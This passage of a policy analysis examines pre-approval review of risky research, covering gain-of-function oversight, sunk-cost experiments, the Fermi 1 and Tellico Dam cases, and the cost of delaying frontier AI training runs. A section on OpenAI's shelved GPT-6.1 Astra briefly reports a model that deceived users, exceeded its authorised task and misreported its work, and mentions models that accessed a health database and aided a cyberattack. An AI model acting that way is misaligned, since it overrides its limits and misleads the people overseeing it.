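Disagreement of this kind continued over the Risky Research Review Act, a bill that would require an independent board, appointed by the president, to approve federally funded work on enhanced pathogens. A Senate committee approved the bill in September 2024, and legislators reintroduced it in both chambers in March 2025. The American Society for Microbiology, which represents researchers in the field, opposed it. Its director of federal affairs asked what the bill would add when agencies were already adopting new White House guidance.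 Three biosafety specialists objected that the board could review every life sciences proposal, including harmless ones, and would be open to political pressure.

Supporters of strict rules also lobbied. Bryce Nickels told Undark that he and Ebright were among the scientists Senator Rand Paul's office consulted on the bill, and that he regarded it as a de facto ban on gain-of-function research.

Complaints about delay reached officials, as the biosecurity board's 2023 meeting showed, but they were one argument among several. The same scientists who wanted a quick decision also wanted time to influence it, and consultation can make the wait longer. In January 2013, while Kawaoka was waiting, NIH had just revised its draft funding rules after a conference and public comments. CDC was also planning to allow another 30 days for comment on whether to put H5N1 under stricter laboratory controls.

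### Work that never reached a reviewer

These responses matter more because the review did not catch most of the risky work. The panel saw only four projects. Ebright told the Senate subcommittee that the system "has existed primarily on paper" and that most of the projects it should have covered, including EcoHealth's, never reached the panel. He is a long-standing critic, and NIH disputes his reading of the EcoHealth grant.

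The review did not cover privately funded work because White House officials had understood that the government paid for most research of this kind. They could not tell GAO how much was privately funded. In April 2021 an institution voluntarily told CDC that it planned to combine parts of the SARS and SARS-CoV-2 viruses, and CDC put such hybrids on the restricted list that November. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* describes the laboratory as privately funded and reports that the government would not have known about the project without the disclosure.

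The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that research abroad could also escape some of the rules. The 2026 policy bars federal money for researchers in China and certain other countries and requires checks on foreign partners' safety standards. That gives the government more control over its own money, but Congress would have to pass a new law to extend the rules to private money, according to Huxiu.

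### What AI developers could do

No US developer has yet faced a review of its training plans, so the evidence from AI is mostly about whether developers could avoid such a review and whether they already do something similar for other reasons.

During a release review, the developer's staff can keep using the model internally. This makes the wait easier for the developer than for a scientist whose grant is on hold, who has no result to use. The developer still loses sales and customer feedback, so internal use makes up for only part of the delay.

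Companies ordinarily use models internally before release, so such use does not show that slow reviews prolong it. But a longer release review would lengthen the period in which only the developer's staff work with the model, and some of the danger arises then. A regulator could address this by reviewing internal use too.

Dividing one project into several can be innocent. When the influenza research centres came up for review in 2019, NIAID had the enhanced-pathogen work removed and funded the rest, according to HHS. Officials could see both parts and knew which one they had refused.

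The parts of an AI project are harder to tell apart, and legal thresholds make the boundaries between them important. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold applies to cumulative training computation, which should discourage developers from simply dividing a project, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. Dividing a project has practical drawbacks too, since the developer needs one capable model at the end and its computing records would connect the parts. There is no documented case of a developer dividing a project to escape review.

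Developers have clearly put more effort into the stages after pretraining, though apparently for technical reasons. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) described reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and that some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. One estimate put the world's supply of text at about 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, while leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. Companies were turning to "reasoning" systems instead. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit, and did not suggest that anyone had changed methods to avoid regulation.

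Moving away from large pretraining runs could still weaken a review. Caputo argues that rules based on the scale of pretraining worked partly because large runs were visible and their results roughly predictable, and that regulators lose this advantage if the gains come from elsewhere. Laboratory reviewers often want researchers to change their methods, as with the influenza centres. But an AI developer that changes its training method may still produce an equally dangerous model, so a regulator should not assume that a smaller pretraining run means a safer project.

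Moving a training run abroad is in some ways easier than moving a virology laboratory. Engineers can control a distant data centre from their usual desks, and nobody has to ship a virus or build a containment room. But few places have enough chips and electricity for a frontier run, and US export controls restrict where the most advanced chips can go. A company that stays in the United States also remains subject to US law, so a rule could cover its training runs in any country.

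Fouchier could restart because the US restriction applied to NIH funding and he had other funding. Similarly, developers could avoid a training rule that applied only to data centres on US soil by training abroad. It is too early to know whether they would. Companies might also train abroad for cheaper power or available chips, so even a clear rise in foreign training would not by itself show that they were avoiding review.

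### How a slower review can miss more

A longer review gives officials time to ask more questions, so it may well find more problems in each project. But it can find fewer problems overall if the wait drives projects away. Suppose 100 projects each have one serious flaw. If 80 go through a quick review that catches half the flaws, researchers correct 40 projects. If only 40 go through a slower review that catches three-quarters of the flaws, researchers correct 30. If the projects that avoid review go ahead elsewhere, 60 flawed projects proceed in the first case and 70 in the second. The slower review would need to receive at least 54 projects to lead to more corrections than the quick one.

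The result changes if some researchers give up. Suppose 20 of the 60 projects that never reach the slower review are abandoned. Then only 50 flawed projects go ahead, fewer than under the quick review, although the world also loses whatever those 20 would have discovered. So a regulator needs to know how many projects are missing and how many of those moved to another funder, because the ones that moved are still dangerous.

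Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers for pathogen research, because nobody counted the projects that escaped review. It should be easier for frontier AI, because a handful of companies do most of the work and they need enormous data centres. If every large developer had to report its major training projects, including those it believed were exempt, a regulator could at least count the projects that were never reviewed.

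## Why spent money makes refusal harder

A reviewer may be right to refuse a project on its first day and right to approve it a year later, even if its dangers have not changed, because a half-finished project costs less to complete than a new one and stopping it saves less. People also dislike abandoning something that has already cost a lot, even when finishing it does no good. Better reasoning can overcome that dislike, but even a perfectly rational reviewer would have to take the lower cost of finishing into account.

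### What a refusal can still save

Suppose a training run costs $500 million and is worth $600 million to society, not counting any harm it might do. The developer's spending counts as a cost to society here because the chips, electricity and engineers could have been used for something else. Let H be the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's cost multiplied by its probability.

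Before the run starts, all $500 million is avoidable, so approval leaves society better off only if 600 − 500 − H is more than zero, which means H must be below $100 million.

Now suppose the developer has already spent $400 million when the reviewer decides. A refusal then saves only the remaining $100 million. The finished run is worth $600 million, so approval is now justified if H is below $500 million. In general, the reviewer should approve whenever H is less than the value of the finished run minus the money a refusal would save.

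| Already spent or committed | Avoidable cost | Approval is justified if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 million | $100 million |
| $200 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $400 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| $500 million | $0 | $600 million |

Committed costs have the same effect as sunk ones. A developer that signs a $400 million contract for computing time, with no right to cancel or resell it, raises the limit on H before training begins.

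If H is $300 million, the reviewer should refuse the run on the first day, because it would leave society $200 million worse off. Once the developer has spent $400 million, stopping would mean a total loss of $400 million, while finishing would reduce that loss to $200 million. The reviewer is then right to approve the run, although the developer should not have been allowed to spend so much before the decision.

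A developer can therefore improve its case by spending before it asks. Suppose it would collect the whole $600 million as revenue while other people suffered the harm. If it asks first, the reviewer refuses and the developer earns nothing. If it spends $400 million and then asks, it may get approval and make a $100 million profit. Spending first is profitable on average only if the chance of approval is above 80 percent, because the developer would lose four times as much from a refusal as it would gain from an approval.

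A reviewer could make this a bad bet by refusing more than one in five of these late applications. But that policy is hard to keep to, because in each case approval is the better choice when the decision is made. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same difficulty in their economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of houses on a flood plain. Few people will build there if they believe the government will never build flood defences. But if they expect it to protect whatever houses exist, they will build, and the defences then become worth paying for.

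At least one nuclear industry executive saw early spending as a way to make refusal harder. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes the unnamed executive, who told a magazine that the trick was to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, the executive said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". One anonymous remark can't show how common this strategy was. Arkes and Blumer call it irrational to continue a project because of money already spent, but that is only partly fair, because a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build.

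The calculation helps the developer only if the reviewer counts the developer's costs, which some laws forbid. A reviewer who must decide only whether a model is safe enough applies the same limit to H before and after the run. Spending early then gains the developer nothing unless the reviewer breaks the rule, perhaps without noticing.

### Experiments on sunk costs

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. Arkes and Blumer tested it in ten experiments, mostly short questionnaires given to college students in Ohio and Oregon.

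In a well-known experiment on sunk costs, students imagined they were president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a radar-proof plane that was also much faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the money to finish their own plane. Other students read about the same rival plane, but in their version the company had spent nothing yet, and an employee suggested using the last $1 million of its research funds on the project. Only 10 of these 60 students agreed to fund it.

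The two versions were meant to differ only in the earlier spending, so the remaining cost was $1 million in both. But for that money, the first group got a $10 million plane and the second group got a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran the second version again with a $10 million budget. Again 10 of 60 students agreed, so the students who refused probably weren't doing so for fear of ending up with a cheap plane. But these students had ten times as much left to pay as the first group. No version of the experiment offered the same plane for the same remaining cost, so the lower cost of finishing could explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the rival's plane was better in every way the story mentioned.

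The simpler experiments avoid this problem. In one, students imagined they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be returned or sold. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

In a test with real money, Arkes and Blumer had a university theatre randomly charge season-ticket buyers the full price of $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. Each group had only 17 to 19 people, so this is fairly weak evidence, and it suggests that the effect wears off after some months.

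Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested whether people put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. Staw asked 240 business students to manage a company's research budget. Half chose which of two divisions should get an initial $10 million, and the others learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million. The other three groups gave it between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million.

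Later studies support the effect but suggest that its size varies a lot. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, had 36 research groups repeat a question about going to a football game in freezing weather. People said they were more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it was free. The difference was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, found that larger sunk costs and responsibility for the original decision both tended to make people persist with a failing project. But Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, had people play a treasure-hunting computer game for money and found small and erratic effects.

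A reviewer judges someone else's spending, so the results for outsiders matter most here. In Staw's experiment, students who had not made the failed choice showed little sign of putting more money into it. Arkes and Blumer got a different result when they rewrote their aeroplane story so that the students were no longer president of the company. Of 58 students, 37 thought the company should finish a plane it had mostly paid for. In a group of 37 asked about starting a plane from nothing, 2 thought it should. Students were less willing to spend in both cases than when they were president, but the gap only fell from 69 to 58 percentage points.

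In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Christopher Olivola found that people changed their own choices because of what someone else had spent (*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, 2018). It made no clear difference how close they were to that person or whether that person would find out.

None of these people was a regulator. They answered questions about imaginary choices, usually alone, whereas a review panel has written criteria, expert members and weeks to argue. Those advantages may protect a panel, but knowing about the effect doesn't seem to be enough. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics course that term, and about a third chose the more expensive trip, much the same as among students who had never studied economics. More recent research by Ronayne and colleagues (2021), cited in *Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry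 on the website BehavioralEconomics.com, suggests that people who are better at stopping to check their first answer are less prone to the effect.

Sunk costs can also bias a review when the reviewer ignores them, because much of what the reviewer knows about a model's benefits comes from the developer. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars may sincerely expect too much from its model and give the reviewer inflated estimates. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested gave an average of 41 percent, compared with 34 percent for those who had not.

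### Reputation and blame for waste

Arkes and Blumer think people continue mainly because stopping would look wasteful. They tested this with a story about the owner of a printing company who could buy an excellent press for $10,000 from a bankrupt competitor. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When the owner had just spent the $200,000 on another press, only 43 of 81 said so, although the bargain offered the same proportional improvement. Some who declined explained that they already had a good, expensive new press, so the wish not to look wasteful can also stop people from spending.

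Looking wasteful is a danger for public officials. In 1981 the US Senate debated whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion. Senator Denton called ending it "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". The canal opened a few years later and carried far less cargo than its supporters had forecast. Arkes and Blumer point out that the senators may have had other motives and used the waste argument because they expected it to persuade people. Even then, the argument would be a problem for a reviewer, who has to explain a refusal to the same public.

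A reviewer who has approved an earlier stage is more like Staw's students who had made the first choice. Refusing the next stage may look like an admission that the first approval was wrong. Staw, Barsade and Koput found something similar outside the laboratory in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), a study of 132 California banks over nine years. Banks that had changed their senior managers set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. New managers may see the loans more clearly, but they also have a selfish reason to admit losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

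Fear of blame can also push officials towards refusal. If they approve a model and it later helps someone carry out an attack, people will ask who let it through. Whether this fear outweighs the fear of waste depends on which outcome the public would notice. Idle chips and a cancelled product are visible at once, and the company can put a figure on them, but an official who refuses a dangerous project may never be able to prove that it was dangerous, because the accident never happened. After a recent disaster, officials can easily become more afraid of approving a dangerous project than of wasting money.

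### The Fermi reactor

The US Supreme Court considered this problem in 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers*. Five years earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission had let the company start building an experimental reactor, later known as Fermi 1, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers had reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could operate safely there. The commission's rules allowed it to permit construction anyway and leave the full safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. Labour unions sued, and an appeals court agreed that the commission had to settle the safety question before allowing construction.

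The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, understood the unions to be arguing that the commission could not be trusted to ignore an enormous investment. The government and the company accepted that the law barred the commission from considering the investment when it decided on the operating licence, and Brennan would not assume that it would break the law. The company had started building at its own risk and knew that "all its funds may go for naught". The unions could also take part in a later hearing and challenge the result in court.

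Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought this ignored how agencies behave. Once a company had invested millions, Douglas wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this partly to the wish to save the investment and partly to the agency's concern for its reputation: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

The majority's rule deals well with the arithmetic in the $500 million example, because a reviewer who may not count the investment has no reason to relax the limit on harm. But Douglas was describing pressure on the commissioners themselves, which a legal rule can't easily remove. Commissioners who were swayed by the money probably wouldn't say so in their decision, and a court would have trouble detecting it.

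The commission licensed the reactor to operate in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and no significant amount of radiation escaped from the plant. The reactor did not run again until 1970. Two years later the commission refused to extend the reactor's licence, and the plant closed after producing very little electricity.

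Douglas had expected the commission to approve the plant, and it did. That does not prove that the investment influenced the decision, because engineers had spent several more years studying the design and an impartial commission might also have approved it. The accident doesn't prove it either, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly. The refusal in 1972 shows that the commission could eventually close a plant it had allowed someone to build, but by then closing it meant losing much less.

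A huge investment does not guarantee approval, and some far more expensive nuclear plants never opened. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and was essentially complete by the mid-1980s. Federal regulators gave it a full operating licence in 1989, but the state and county had refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed without ever operating commercially. However, it was state and local governments that stopped the plant, not the agency that had supervised its construction.

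### The Tellico Dam

The clearest case of an outside body stopping a nearly finished project is *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company that builds dams and supplies electricity, began work on the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist discovered the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act later that year, and the government soon listed the fish as endangered.

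The trial judge accepted that the reservoir would probably destroy the fish's habitat but refused to stop the dam, partly because stopping it would waste about $53 million of the $78 million already spent. This is an almost pure sunk-cost argument, since finishing the dam wouldn't recover the $53 million either. The judge also believed that Congress intended the project to go ahead, because Congress had kept funding it after learning about the fish.

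By the time the Supreme Court heard the case, TVA had spent more than $100 million. The court halted the dam by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had told federal agencies not to jeopardise endangered species and did not allow courts to weigh that duty against the cost of a dam. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in dissent that he could not believe Congress had intended the law to apply to a project so close to completion.

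Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials with the power to grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on the committee, observed that the dam was about 95 percent complete and that its benefits still would not cover the cost of finishing it. The committee had left sunk costs out of the comparison, as economists recommend.

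Congress exempted the dam anyway, with a provision attached to a spending bill that President Carter signed in September 1979. TVA filled the reservoir two months later. The fish survived because biologists moved some to other rivers and found more elsewhere, and the government took it off the list of threatened species in 2022.

The Tellico refusal lasted only 15 months, even though it rested on a strict law, the highest court upheld it and a committee of experts agreed with it on economic grounds. Congress gave in partly because the dam had powerful local supporters and many members thought it absurd to stop it for a small fish. But the money already spent also mattered, because a nearly finished dam gave those supporters a much better argument than a planned one would have. If an AI reviewer refused to approve a finished model, the company could make the same kind of appeal to the legislature.

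### Four decisions on pathogen research

The P3CO record fits the idea that money already spent on a project helps the applicant. The panel approved, with changes, the two projects that NIH had funded before the 2014 pause. It did not accept the two projects from 2019 and 2024 as proposed.

But a panel choosing two of the four projects at random would have picked the two older ones one time in six. The four decisions were also not fully independent. NIAID referred both older projects in 2018 and both involved bird flu in mammals, so whatever persuaded the panel about one may have persuaded it about the other.

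It is also hard to say which projects had sunk costs. The older grants paid for other research during the pause, so the government may have spent fairly little on the disputed experiments. The laboratories did have trained staff and earlier results to build on, though. The later applicants had made investments too. NIAID had supported the network of influenza centres since 2007, and the SARS-CoV-2 team had already built its viruses and tested them in animals before it asked NIH for money.

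The scientific case for the experiments may explain more. According to HHS, the panel found that no safer method could answer the older projects' questions equally well, whereas GAO reported that the researchers behind the 2019 proposal switched to other methods. Officials could also add special conditions to the older grants, which made approval with changes easier. The panel may also have become stricter. Its members' identities are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the same people made all four decisions, and by 2024 the Covid-19 pandemic had made any work on altered coronaviruses much more controversial.

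The panel might have favoured projects that NIH was already funding, but four cases are too few to tell. A better test would compare a larger set of proposals with similar risks, some for new work and others for work already under way.

According to the applicant's account to Undark, delay in the 2024 case weakened the case for approval by making the results less useful. In the $500 million example, if the developer spends nothing while it waits and the value of the run falls from $600 million to $450 million, the reviewer should refuse the run even if H is zero. A long review can therefore make a refusal harder or easier to justify, depending on whether the applicant is spending money in the meantime and how quickly the project loses value.

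### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in staying within its authorised task and in how it reported its work to the user. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the tests found more deception than in the earlier model.

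OpenAI had paid to develop this model and still gave up the release, so sunk costs don't always lead to approval. But this was a weaker test than a refusal by a regulator, because OpenAI's own staff evaluated the model and the company made the decision. It could weigh the lost sales against the damage a deceptive product might do to its business. It also had reason to fear blame for releasing the model, because another OpenAI model had recently got into an Australian health database and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls that same month for slower AI development.

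The company also had other products to sell. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the cancelled model was an update to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have come out.

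OpenAI's loss on GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how much of the work it could reuse, and the company has not published the figures. A developer can build several products from one pretrained model. The short gap between GPT-6 Astra and its planned update makes it plausible that they shared one, although OpenAI could also have trained them separately in parallel.

Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra shared a pretrained base model, and that producing such a model costs $500 million, with post-training accounting for 20 percent. Post-training GPT-6.1 Astra would then have cost about $100 million. The other $400 million would have paid for the base model, which would still be earning revenue through GPT-6 Astra. The loss would be smaller still if the engineers reused training data, software or lessons from the failed tests in GPT-6.2 Astra. The main remaining cost would be a few weeks of sales that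 a better model might have brought in. If OpenAI had pretrained GPT-6.1 Astra from scratch and reused none of it, the company would have lost the full $500 million.

If OpenAI lost little, this case is weak evidence about whether a reviewer could refuse a new and very expensive model with nothing to replace it. OpenAI abandoned at least one other unreleased model in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company deactivated a model it had never publicly named, after the model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm had happened by then, which made the model much harder to defend, however much it had cost.

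## What it costs to delay a training run

A month-long review could cost an AI developer hundreds of millions of dollars or very little. The cost depends mainly on whether the reserved chips can be used for other work and whether the developer loses customers in the meantime. Money already spent makes a project harder to refuse, but it is not a cost of delay, because it stays the same however long the review takes.

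### What the largest runs cost

As of July 2026, the most expensive known training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These figures come from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and computing. The tenfold increase means that the cost roughly doubled every year. The estimates include the cost of energy and of the portion of the chips' working life that each run used, but not salaries or the experiments that came before the run.

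According to Epoch AI, the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Cost has grown more slowly, largely because newer chips do more work per dollar. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Leading companies seldom publish this number, so there may well have been larger runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a simple formula:

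Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which Denain and Wu take to be 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. They mostly use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that of Nvidia's H800 chip. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. At 25 percent utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 560 million chip-hours, or nearly eight months on 100,000 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.4 billion. At 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $600 million, so any single figure for the cost of a frontier run is fairly rough.

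The final run is only a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. They also studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the size of its released models, and compared it with the research computing bill for a period starting three months earlier. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

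The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. They are also shares of a whole year's spending, so a final run may use a much larger share of the chips during the weeks it lasts. Still, they suggest that a developer waiting to start a final run can continue most of its research.

### What developers owe for chips

The most detailed recent accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts its computing bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion, with most of it spent on research and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure alone. That is more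 than Downing's total, so it probably includes other costs.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or a little over $100 million a day, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

Anthropic's future obligations are larger still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, an average of $194 million a day. Kahn notes that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing even if customers make little use of its models. But most of the contracts cover more than one project, so they do not show what it would cost to delay a single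 run.

The price of an hour on one chip is more useful for that. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 for an H800, but they were estimating what companies had spent in 2024 and 2025. A large lease from 2026 gives a newer figure. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of another, as clawdbytes (2026) reports. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Dividing the whole payment by that capacity gives $5.71 an hour for each H100's worth of computing, which is an upper limit because the payment also covers part of the second data centre.

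### A formula for the cost of delay

The cost of delay is

d × [(1 − u) × K + L]

where

- d is the number of days by which the review really postpones the project. It equals the length of the review minus any days on which the developer would have been doing other necessary work anyway.
- K is the daily cost of the reserved chips.
- u is the share of the chips' value that the developer keeps by using them for something else. It is 0 if they stand idle and 1 if the other work is worth as much as the chips cost.
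- L is the daily loss from releasing the model later.

The rent on idle chips is a cost of delay, even though the developer owes it with or without a review. The training run will still need its full number of days after the approval, so if the chips stand idle for 30 days, the developer has paid for 30 days of computing it never got.

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent during a delay, but it loses part of their working life, because newer chips will soon make them less valuable. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner spreads the building cost over five years and ignores interest, building and running it costs about $23 million a day. This estimate is somewhat too high because the buildings will outlast the chips.

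Suppose a developer has reserved 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour and loses nothing from a later release, so L is zero. The chips cost $6 million a day. A 30-day review costs $180 million if they stand idle, but only $36 million if the developer keeps 80 percent of their value. If the developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days preparing data and running small experiments anyway, d falls to 10. The review then costs $60 million if the chips stand idle and $12 million if the developer keeps 80 percent of their value.

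The same calculation at other prices gives these results, in millions of dollars:

| Price per chip-hour | Chips per day (K) | 30 days, idle | 30 days, 80% kept | 10 days, idle | 10 days, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (low end, Denain and Wu) | 3.6 | 108 | 22 | 36 | 7 |
| $2.50 (example) | 6 | 180 | 36 | 60 | 12 |
| $3.00 (high end, Denain and Wu) | 7.2 | 216 | 43 | 72 | 14 |
| $5.71 (upper limit from the xAI lease) | 13.7 | 411 | 82 | 137 | 27 |

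A delay costs nearly four times as much at the highest chip price as at the lowest. At any price, reuse and overlap together cut that cost to one-fifteenth. A regulator who wants to keep the cost down should therefore focus more on when the review starts and what the chips can do in the meantime than on chip prices.

The delay can also be longer than the review. A 30-day review might delay the project by 60 days if another team has booked the cluster for the following month, or if the lease ends before the postponed run would finish.

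### What waiting chips can do

While a training run is delayed, a developer can use the chips to serve customers, run experiments or improve a model it already has. The last option is practical because post-training does not depend on a new pretraining run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says a company that can't yet start pretraining can spend the time on reinforcement learning that teaches its latest model to write code and solve science problems.

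Moving work between chips takes some preparation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to different types of chips at several cloud companies. The software is meant to save money and avoid depending on one supplier, but it should also make finding work for chips easier during a review.

Serving customers may be the most profitable use of chips freed by a delayed run. Forlini reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, so each dollar of computing brought in about two dollars. If customers are waiting for capacity, the freed chips could earn more than their rent, and any loss from the delay would come from releasing the model later. But two dollars is an average, and a company that already meets demand would earn little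 from more chips.

The developer could also rent the chips to someone else. xAI built its data centres to compete with companies such as Anthropic and then leased one to Anthropic, which shows that another developer will pay for a training cluster. But Anthropic pays by the year, and a tenant who wants 100,000 chips for exactly 30 days may be much harder to find.

A developer that wants a quick decision has a reason to understate u, and outsiders can't easily check it. Records of how the company uses its chips would help. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and other research, with an independent auditor to verify the figures. Their example disclosure includes a share for idle chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside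 frontier labs* also proposes publishing how companies allocate computing, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Larsen and Dean want the data to slow AI development, but a reviewer could also use it to test a claim that chips were idle.

### Lost and postponed sales

The loss from a later release, L, is harder to estimate than the cost of the chips because it depends on what customers do. Suppose a new model would add $10 million a day to profit for the 300 days until its successor replaces it, or $3 billion in total.

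If a 30-day delay also moves the successor back by 30 days, the model still sells for 300 days and the developer gets the $3 billion a month later. At 10 percent interest a year, the wait costs about $25 million, so L is about $0.8 million a day. If the successor arrives on its original date, the model sells for only 270 days. The developer loses $300 million, so L is $10 million a day.

A developer with a good model already on sale keeps most of its revenue while it waits, but it loses the extra income the new model would have brought in and any customers who leave for a rival.

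Customers can leave quickly. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future purchases, less than three months' sales at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic has offered discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel. Such contracts would make a delay less costly because fewer customers could leave during it.

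Even a small loss of sales can cost more than renting the chips. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $127 million a day. If a delay cost a company of that size 5 percent of its sales, L would be about $6.4 million a day, ignoring what it saves by serving fewer customers. That is more than the full rent of the 100,000 chips in the example. The cheapest case at $2.50 an hour, a 10-day delay with 80 percent of the chips' value kept, would then cost $76 million instead of $12 million.

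No developer has published an estimate of L for a delayed run. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure could be close to zero for a company whose customers are happy with its current model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the largest documented delay, Anthropic voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it to delay.

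Anthropic, a leading developer, accepted a wait as long as a prior review might take, during intense competition. It made this decision itself, so the wait was not a prior review.

According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company kept selling its current models and was moving more than 100 technical employees from improving and running models to work such as alignment. The formula leaves out salaries, but a delay also costs the company less if its staff have other useful work.

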